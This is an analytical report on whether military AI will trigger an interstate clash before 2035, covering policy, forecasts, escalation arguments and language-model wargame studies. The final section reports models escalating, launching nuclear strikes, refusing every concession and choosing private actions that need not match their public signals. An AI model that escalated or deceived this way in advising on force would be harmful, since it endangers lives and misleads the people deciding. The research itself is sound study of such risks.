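# Will AI decision support or autonomy trigger a real interstate military clash before 2035?

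## What would count as a clash triggered by AI, and how militaries control AI now

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, identify targets, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. In the 2026 US war with Iran, both sides used AI to find and track each other's forces, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Scholars of strategic stability, who study what keeps rival nuclear powers from attacking one another, disagree about where this leads. Some expect errors and machine speed to pull states into fights that nobody chose or, at the extreme, into a "flash war" in which opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. Others think that leaders will keep firm control of any decision to fight, and that better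 information could prevent some clashes.

The question here is whether military AI will cause two states' armed forces to fight before 2035 when they otherwise would not have. This is much narrower than whether military AI is dangerous in general, and it can be answered only once it is clear what counts as a clash triggered by AI.

### The terms

AI decision support is software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a program might rank radar contacts by threat for a ship's watch officer. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on.

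This report takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the US Department of Defense's standing policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A missile that homes in on a particular formation of tanks chosen by an operator is only semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a type of target is not a "specific target group". Other governments define the term differently, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition.

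Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. For example, software might label a truck as a missile launcher, and an analyst might pass the label on even though a photograph in the same file shows a crane on the truck. Bad intelligence work is older than AI, but Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from (interviewed in Keating 2026, *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*). Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects the problem to be worst in a crisis, when people are short of time and under extreme stress.

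Escalation, meaning a step up in the intensity or scope of a conflict, comes in different kinds according to what the people responsible intended:

- Deliberate escalation is a step whose author knows that the other side will see it as one, such as bombing an airbase on the enemy's mainland for the first time.
- Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. A commander destroys a radar to protect his aircraft, unaware that the enemy also relies on it for warning of nuclear attack.
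- Accidental escalation is an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a patrol drone misreading a signal and firing on a foreign coastguard cutter.

Autonomous weapons mostly pose a risk of accidental escalation, but AI decision support can contribute to any of the three kinds of escalation. For example, a commander who orders a strike because software falsely reported an attack has escalated deliberately.

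### The test

An interstate clash is a use of armed force by one state's military against another's, short of war or at its start. An AI-triggered clash is one that would not have happened when it did without an AI system's output or action. The answer to the question is yes only if such a clash occurs by the end of 2034.

The word "then" means that a clash counts even if two states were already heading for a fight and a false alarm from an AI system only brought it forward by a year. It does not count if the generals had already decided to attack and AI only helped them choose the aim points. AI involvement alone is not enough, because by the early 2030s some AI system will probably have contributed to the intelligence behind nearly every military operation by a major power. Almost any clash involving a major power would then meet that test, whether or not AI caused it.

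Errors inside an existing war, however grave, do not count either. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (Agahi, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, 2026). Keating attributes the strike to data that were probably outdated, and describes the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control software, as still in question. Even if AI was entirely to blame, the error did not start a separate clash, because the United States and Iran were at war regardless. When two militaries are already shooting at each other, nobody can show that they would have held their fire without AI.

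The exclusion no longer applies once another state becomes involved. If an AI error in that war had led US forces to fire on a third country's warship, and that country's navy had fired back, two militaries previously at peace would have been fighting. For this reason, it is alarming that a false, AI-assisted report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship during the same war.

It is hard to prove that a clash would not have happened without AI, mainly because militaries are secretive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes a de facto standard among Pentagon officials of not discussing which weapons go through autonomy reviews. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as "largely unforthcoming". Other militaries are hardly more open.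 Shanahan warns that even leaders could be unaware that AI has shaped their picture of events. Governments also have reasons to misreport the cause, and might blame a malfunction for a deliberate attack or present a software failure as a deliberate decision.

So there are really two probabilities, one that an AI-triggered clash happens and a lower one that outsiders ever learn that AI triggered it.

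### How often states clash, and what forecasters expect

The Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of conflict, lists 95 interstate wars between 1816 and 2007, counting only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths. That is about one every two years, a rate that would produce about four in the eight years from 2027 to 2034. The project's separate list of militarised disputes, which also includes threats and shows of force, has more than 2,000 entries for 1816 to 2014, or at least ten a year. The rate of clashes short of war falls between these two. A few dozen over eight years is a reasonable guess, but a loose one, because there are far more states now than in 1816 and the count depends heavily on whether warning shots qualify.

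In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, and the forecasting platform Metaculus surveyed forecasters whose track records ranked in the platform's top 2%. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reports their median estimate of 19% for an air or maritime incident between US and Chinese forces before 2028. The incident had to cause military casualties, so shooting down an unmanned aircraft would not have qualified, although one military destroying another's drone does count as a clash under the definition given above. The forecasters cited the growing use of drones as a reason for a lower estimate. They also gave a 27% chance that Chinese troops would fight in foreign or contested territory before 2028, with at least five deaths. These estimates are now four years old and are best read as a record of what careful people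 thought at the time.

Metaculus also hosts a question with the same horizon as this report, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021). In November 2025, the latest reading available, it stood at 15% with 575 forecasters. A companion question about a US-China war before 2050 also stood at 15%, with only 60 forecasters. Together, the two figures would imply no risk between 2035 and 2050, which is implausible, so it would be unwise to treat either as accurate to within a few points.

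None of these questions is about whether AI would trigger a clash, and there appears to be no public forecast of that. The closest was in the 2022 exercise, which covered whether the United States or China would build neural networks into nuclear command systems by 2028. Secrecy can greatly lower such estimates. One forecaster gave a 70% chance that China would do it but only a 15% chance that the public would find out, which multiplies to about 10%.

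Without a forecast, simple arithmetic can at least show what an estimate would depend on. Suppose that N interstate clashes occur by the end of 2034, and that each has the same chance f of being triggered by AI. The chance that any one clash is not AI-triggered is 1 − f. If the clashes are independent, the chance that none of them is AI-triggered is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times, so:

P(at least one AI-triggered clash) = 1 − (1 − f)^N

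With N = 20, the result is 18% if f is 1% and 64% if f is 5%. It passes one half when f is about 3.4%. These inputs are illustrative, and no dataset gives a value for f. But because there are many clashes, even someone who thinks AI almost never causes them has to take the question seriously. Small differences in f also matter, since people who estimate it at 1% and at 5% would both call AI-triggered clashes rare but would disagree about whether at least one is more likely than not.

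If f is 5% but secrecy means outsiders identify only half of the AI-triggered cases, the chance of at least one known case falls from 64% to about 40%. The weakest assumption is that clashes are independent. Clashes bunch together, often between the same two states using the same equipment, and a fault in one widely used system could produce several at once. For a given f, this bunching lowers the chance of seeing at least one AI-triggered clash. On the other hand, f is unlikely to stay constant while militaries are adopting AI this quickly.

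### What governments allow

How large f can get depends partly on what governments let AI do. They have made their firmest promises about the decision to launch nuclear weapons. They have promised much less about conventional weapons, and almost nothing about the software that shapes what commanders believe is happening.

In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan welcomes the statement but notes that it is nonbinding. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a similar commitment in a 2022 UN working paper, which did not mention AI by name. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, but as a statement of policy rather than an outright ban. AI Frontiers argues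 that Biden and Xi could make their pledge easily because no leader would hand over the most important decision of his life anyway. That seems right, so the pledge probably changed little about how either country behaves.

The promise also covers only the decision to launch. AI can still be used in earlier steps, including the early-warning systems that detect missiles and the analysis of their output. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks, and a Pentagon plan from September 2026 to search for threats by combining satellite, radar and other intelligence. Both might well make false alarms rarer, and neither conflicts with what Biden and Xi agreed.

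The main US rule for conventional weapons is still Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service stresses that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not manually control each attack. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request further input. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding.

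Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against incoming fire do not need the senior review, provided that they aim at equipment rather than people. Militaries have good reasons for this exception, since no crew can pick each target by hand in a salvo of missiles. But these are also the weapons most likely to be switched on when rival forces meet at close quarters in peacetime. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires notice of any waiver, with the reasons and the expected duration. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the notice is due within 30 days after the waiver is issued, by which time the weapon could be in use. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to an AI program that recommends a strike to a human commander.

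U.S. policy has since moved towards faster adoption of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 came with an order that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive action against it. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

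NSPM-11 also rescinded a 2024 memorandum, along with associated guidance that had barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. A Senate committee has tried to fill the gap with draft legislation that would flatly prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses and require records of how autonomous weapons select targets. These measures would make AI-triggered clashes easier to identify afterwards. Liang was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the legislation.

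Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring the US military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives October 1, 2027 as the target for initial operations. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. If the plan holds, the command will be operating for most of the period before 2035.

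China calls its equivalent programme "intelligentized" warfare. According to AI Frontiers, the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up attacks on an enemy's chain of sensors and shooters, coordinate drone swarms, and fuse data across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A study of more than 9,000 of its AI-related requests for proposals found none for nuclear decisions. Only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a nuclear launch, and the leadership seems to want AI that tightens Beijing's hold over its forces. This should make the party wary of weapons that act on their own, but not of decision support, which is most of what the army is asking for.

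Russia has made no public pledge comparable to the Biden-Xi statement. It still has Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that can pass launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack has destroyed the country's leadership. According to most published accounts, a small crew of officers in a bunker carries out the final step, so Perimeter is better described as older automation with human operators than as AI. Russia has also been the most consistent opponent of new international rules. It voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 (passed 152 to 4) and against the next one a year later (passed 166 to 3).

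The United States supported both resolutions but later changed sides. When the General Assembly's disarmament committee took up the subject again in November 2025, 156 states voted in favour and 5, including the United States and Russia, voted against. Both countries also opposed a separate resolution that autumn on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the votes mainly show where the large military powers stand.

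States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but none is in force. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* lists the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom among the states that have consistently resisted negotiating binding rules there. The forum works by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control", a stricter phrase than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Australia was not one of them, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

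Voluntary declarations have not done much better. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, 61 states backed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. A separate US-led declaration on military AI had 58 endorsements by late 2024. Its first draft included a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Shanahan found that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

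The most practical current proposal is a mechanism through which the United States and China would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The United States proposed it in September 2026, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). The mechanism would not restrict any weapon or software, but it might let one side quickly say that a machine had made a mistake and give the other side some reason to wait before firing back.

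## Arguments about how AI could start or prevent a clash

The best-known argument that AI could start a war is that fighting will become too fast for one side to explain that a machine made a mistake before the other side shoots back. Other arguments do not depend on speed. AI could give leaders a false picture of events, make them fear for their nuclear forces, or lead them to expect few losses from fighting.

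### Speed

In May 2010, automated trading programs caused a trillion-dollar stock market "flash crash" that lasted about 36 minutes, as *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) recounts. Exchanges now have circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Foreign Policy* (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safe, and warned that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash.

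CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Scharre wrote with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, explains how AI could draw two militaries into a clash. Each side gives machines more authority to act because it expects to lose if it waits for human approval and its enemy does not. During a crisis, both send these machines into the same disputed sea or airspace. One machine then does something its commander would not have ordered, such as crossing a border or firing on a misidentified aircraft. The other side's machines respond as programmed, and the shooting spreads before anyone in authority understands what is happening.

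AI could start a clash without malfunctioning. A human captain can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard it when it no longer makes sense. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI of 2021 could not understand guidance that broad. Today's language models can, although it is far from clear that they would apply it reliably in combat, and many weapons run on much simpler software. Two of the paper's other concerns hold up better. Operators cannot recall a machine that has lost contact with them, even if their leaders want to stop fighting. The other side also cannot tell whether the machine's attack was ordered or accidental, so it might retaliate for an accident.

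Political leaders could add to the danger by automating military responses. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which leaders program their red lines into drone fleets to look tough in negotiations. One violation then triggers an automated response that crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the exchange escalates into a global war.

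That ending is hard to believe because war differs from share trading. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, whereas a destroyer carries about a hundred missiles and then has to reload. Ships and troops take days to move, and leaders can refuse to send more. An automated exchange would probably end within hours, and the two governments would then have to decide whether to continue.

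But this is a much better reply to fears of a flash war than to fears of an AI-triggered clash. If two ships' automated defences fire on each other for ninety seconds, that is a clash, even if leaders then halt the fighting before it becomes a flash war. The dispute about a clash is over an earlier step, which is whether militaries will place weapons that can fire without permission within range of a rival in peacetime and leave that setting switched on. They have done so with ship defences for decades, but only in limited numbers and usually with a crew watching. Scharre himself, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expected warfare by large autonomous swarms to arrive over the next several decades, which could easily mean after 2034.

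Automation might also slow a crisis down. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz and Scharre wrote with Alexander Velez-Green, notes that autonomous systems could give leaders more time as well as less. For example, a commander can let an uncrewed ship take the first hit, which no responsible commander would do with 300 sailors aboard.

Horowitz and Scharre mainly propose confidence-building measures, which are steps that rivals take to avoid a war neither wants. The most promising is an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that regulated dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Violations would be visible because outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance, even though they cannot inspect its code. States could also mark autonomous vehicles with lights or radio signals, or keep them out of some areas. A state could act alone by declaring that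 its autonomous ships will fire only if fired upon. If every state adopted that rule, no machine would shoot first unless a sensor falsely detected an attack.

The CNAS paper acknowledges that a ban on autonomous vehicles would help most in areas whose ownership states dispute, where staying out could look like giving up a claim. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the existing rules for attacking merchant ships without exposing themselves, so navies abandoned the rules. US and Chinese forces have continued to have air and naval incidents despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. But India and China mostly kept to an agreement not to use firearms when their troops fought in the Himalayas in 2020, which probably saved lives. These measures seem more likely to limit a clash than to prevent one.

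### Distorted judgment

Militaries buy decision support to gain "decision advantage", the ability to make better decisions faster than the enemy. Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argue in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023) that AI adds a new uncertainty, because commanders cannot be sure when it will fail. They say a technical failure in a crisis could combine with human error and fear of the enemy's next move to produce a miscalculation. James Johnson applies similar reasoning to nuclear powers in his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023). He thinks opaque advice, disinformation and shrinking decision time could cause inadvertent escalation even if no machine has authority to fire. He illustrates the danger with invented crises, which help trace how a misreading might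 spread but are not evidence that one will.

Flawed training data can lead an AI system to give bad advice. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) notes that data that over-represent some regions or types of conflict can distort a system's predictions. There are hardly any data on surprise attacks between major powers.

When attacks are rare, even accurate warning software can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a rival is preparing an attack on one day in a thousand, and that a warning program detects 99% of real preparations and raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. In 1,000 days it will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, so when it sounds, the chance of a real attack is about 9%. An officer who has heard that the program is "99% accurate" might well believe that the alarm is almost certainly real, and automation bias makes this mistake more likely.

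Time pressure makes checking harder. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and choose a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut that to under ten minutes. Leaders also tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, many of the most dangerous options came up in the early days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. The point about time is sound, but hypersonic weapons are a weak example of a risk from AI, because the United States was testing gliding vehicles in the 1960s and better guidance software is only one reason that militaries are fielding these weapons now.

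The best reply is that misperception caused wars long before AI, and good analysis can correct it. Sarah Kreps makes this case in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from the University of Pennsylvania. She argues that uncertainty about a rival's intentions is more destabilising than speed or power. Advanced AI could simulate how the rival would interpret a blockade, for example, and warn leaders of consequences they had missed. Horowitz and Scharre also allow that AI could make military strength easier to judge, and so prevent some conflicts. A simpler program might detect that troops massing on a border have no field hospitals, and classify the deployment as an exercise.

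Kreps's argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can reason and plan across many fields. She expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years and considered the period before it arrives the most dangerous, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. On her timeline, the years to 2034 fall almost entirely within that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is closer to the truth, the benefits Kreps describes could come much sooner, but so could crises over which state is ahead.

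The disagreement is largely about what happens between an AI's analysis and a leader's decision. An error in the analysis causes a clash only if nobody catches it, and an accurate report that the enemy is not about to attack prevents one only if it reaches a leader who is willing to hear it. Rivals will also interfere with the analysis. According to AI Frontiers, participants in recent Chinese wargames have practised how to "break intelligence" by distorting what the enemy's AI perceives.

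Even if AI corrects more errors than it creates, it could still trigger a clash. If it prevents five clashes and causes one, the world is safer, but AI has still triggered a clash.

### Fear for nuclear forces

A nuclear power deters attack by keeping a second-strike force, which is made up of weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate. Militaries protect these weapons by hardening them (as with missile silos) or hiding them (as with submarines and mobile launchers). Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons are making hardening less effective and better sensors are making submarines and launchers harder to hide. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can launch. AI could help an attacker find hidden weapons by picking out a launcher or submarine from a huge volume of sensor data.

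*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) is by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, a US research organisation. According to RAND's announcement, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), they worried less about AI-controlled doomsday machines than about humans taking enormous risks. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes them as saying that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They added that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that already does. This makes sense, because a state that expects to lose its deterrent soon can still use it and has a reason to act quickly.

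The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published three volumes on AI and nuclear risk in 2019 and 2020, covering Europe, East Asia and South Asia. Its 2025 paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, extends the concern to AI outside nuclear command systems. That broader focus seems right, because a conventional surveillance network can threaten a submarine even if it was built to protect merchant ships.

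Some arithmetic shows how good the sensors would have to be. Suppose that a country has 10 missile submarines at sea, and that its enemy finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. The enemy finds all 10 with probability p multiplied by itself 10 times, so:

P(at least one survives) = 1 − p^10

If an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each submarine, at least one survives 65% of the time, and this falls to 10% if the chance is 99%. These figures favor the attacker by assuming that it destroys every submarine it finds at the same moment. An attacker that can find nine submarines in ten would still probably suffer retaliation, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

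The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the enemy's chance of finding one submarine is independent of its chance of finding the others. Submarines in one fleet tend to share a design, so a technique that reveals one will probably reveal the rest. In the extreme case, a new sensor has a 90% chance of working on every submarine and a 10% chance of working on none. The enemy's chance of finding any given submarine is still 90%, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 65% to 10%. A shared design can also help the defender, because one good countermeasure would hide the whole fleet again.

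Optimists expect such a breakthrough to come from swarms of cheap underwater drones, with AI combining faint traces of sound, magnetism and wakes. Sceptics reply that the ocean is vast and noisy, that seawater blocks radio and most light, and that navies will adapt. Even Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University, who are among the optimists, estimate in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the oceans will probably become transparent in the 2050s. A system that exposes every submarine by 2034 therefore looks unlikely.

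Deception should make it less likely still. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that an adversary who controls some of an AI system's inputs can fool it surprisingly easily, for instance by changing how a vehicle is painted. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit deception, which suggests that finders are not sure to win the competition it calls "hiding versus finding". However, deception protects a fleet more reliably than it deters an attack, since an enemy fooled by decoys may believe that it has found everything.

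James Fearon, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, thinks that even AGI is unlikely to free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country that doubts its submarines has many other ways to deliver a weapon, including smuggling one into a city in advance. This is a strong reason to doubt that a state would rationally strike first, but a weaker reason to doubt that one would strike in panic. The dispute depends on whether governments will share Fearon's confidence during a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that the more a country trusts its ability to retaliate, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces.

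The most plausible result before 2035 is much smaller than a nuclear strike. A navy that thinks an AI-driven network is following its missile submarines might sink the drones or ram the ship that launched them. That would be an AI-triggered clash if the network's tracking prompted the attack, whether or not the tracking was accurate.

### Cheaper war

Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that replacing soldiers with machines could make it easier for leaders to go to war. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots makes the same argument. Leaders hesitate to use force partly because their own soldiers might die and voters might punish them for it. A government that can send machines instead might approve a raid it would otherwise have rejected.

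In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND consider whether AI could lead to war by making aggression less costly, but they are sceptical. They expect machines mostly to supplement troops rather than replace them, and to remain expensive. Holding territory still takes people, and a government that sends only drones still has to consider how the enemy will respond. There is also little sign that using machines in place of troops raises public support for war as much as the argument requires. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a RAND doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical intervention.

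These replies are more convincing for invasions than for raids and patrols, where machines can replace people. Even there, replacing people could either raise or lower the risk of a clash. A government may be more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, but the drone's owner may be less willing to retaliate, as officers tended to be in Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames.

The bigger problem is that the political risk falls because no crew is aboard, and remotely piloted drones already achieve that without any autonomy. AI matters when it makes possible uncrewed missions that would otherwise fail, for example by keeping drones flying when the enemy jams their radio links. Even then, a leader who orders a raid because it carries little political risk has not acted on an AI system's output. Lower political risk could therefore make clashes more common while adding few that count as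 AI-triggered.

### The general case for doubt

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay question whether AI can take over decisions about war. They distinguish prediction from judgment. Prediction fills in missing information, such as the probability that an approaching boat is armed. Judgment determines what matters, such as whether an 80% probability justifies firing when a mistake would kill a fishing crew. AI makes prediction easier, which makes judgment more valuable because decisions need both. They expect AI to do well at tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics, and badly at high command, which lacks both.

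If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, humans will become more important in military decisions. This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will take leaders out of the process, but a much weaker one against the idea that AI will distort human judgment, because that requires a human to act on a bad prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack the data and judgment that AI depends on. The line between prediction and judgment is less clear than in 2022, now that a language model can recommend a course of action and produce a fluent argument for it.

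Burdette and his co-authors at RAND examine the widest range of possibilities, with six paths to war. AI could make aggression easier, shift the balance of power, prompt preventive wars to stop such shifts, cause social upheaval that leaders try to redirect abroad, lead to accidents, or distort decisions. They find power shifts and distorted judgment the most credible, but think none of the six is likely to lead directly to a major war, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight catches some errors.

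That conclusion is persuasive for major wars, which need a long series of bad decisions, but less so for a brief exchange of fire, which might need only one. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers whether a state might attack a rival to keep it from developing AGI first and shifting the balance of power. Such an attack would be about AI and could be catastrophic, but it would count as AI-triggered only if an AI system's output had led to it, such as a false estimate that the rival was months from success.

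The June 2026 essay in AI Frontiers argues that leaders are unlikely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because they are reluctant to give up that decision, AI has no data on fighting a nuclear war to learn from, and voters would not stand for it. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". But the essay also argues that AI will make human error more likely, through arms racing, misperception and shorter decision times. It compares current beliefs that AI favours whoever strikes first with similar beliefs about railways and fast-firing artillery before 1914. Those earlier beliefs turned out to be wrong, but they helped to hurry Europe into war.

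All these arguments, including the reassuring ones, rest more on reasoning than on data. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), criticizes researchers for exploring the dangers mainly through literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames designed to illustrate a point rather than test it.

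## Experiments with language models, officials and the public

Researchers have tried to supply some of the missing data by testing how soldiers, officials, the public and language models (AI systems such as GPT or Claude that produce text and increasingly act as agents) respond to simulated crises. These experiments give some idea of what models recommend in a crisis and how readily people accept a machine's advice. They can't measure how often AI will trigger a real clash, because the participants can't use real force.

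### Language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built the game that much of the later work copies or criticises. Eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, could each take up to three actions a day, besides sending messages, for 14 days. They chose from a fixed list of 27 actions that ran from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all now long out of date: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each model played ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

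Each action received a score for severity: −2 for a peaceful action, 0 for a neutral one, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The scores follow the formula 2^x − 4, where x runs from 1 for the mildest category to 6 for the most severe, so the gap between adjacent categories doubles with each step up the scale.

Every model escalated early in the game, and no model's escalation score fell significantly by the end. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. For the base version of GPT-4, nuclear strikes made up about 7% of actions, and one generated explanation was "We have it! Let's use it."

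A country needed six peaceful acts to cancel one act of non-violent escalation, so high totals were hard to avoid and a positive average means little by itself. The nuclear strikes are more worrying because they do not depend on the scoring. The bigger limitation is that no humans played the same game, so there is no way to tell whether people would have done better.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did use human players. In the game, a US carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players recommend whether to let a new AI weapon fire by itself. By the second move, the president has switched the weapon on regardless of their advice, and it has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The players then recommend a response. The version published in conference proceedings had 107 national security experts in 21 teams. A later version has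 214 experts in 48 teams and adds a third language model, GPT-4o.

In the larger sample, GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on only 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon pick targets for a human to fire at, but all three models were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The models simulated individual people poorly. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 recommended.

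Neither the weapon's stated accuracy nor its crew's training had a detectable effect on the human experts' recommendations. There were signs of an accuracy effect in the smaller sample, but they disappeared when the sample doubled. Forty-eight teams are too few to rule out a modest effect, but it is not encouraging that experts gave much the same advice whether the weapon was described as reliable or unreliable.

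In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested more recent models in a longer contest. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation in writing, forecast the other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose actions from a 30-step ladder, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

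In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even a minimal one. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one.

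GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in them. In games with a fixed final turn, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in all eight. In one, it held back for 18 turns and ordered a broad nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war. The deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of each scenario.

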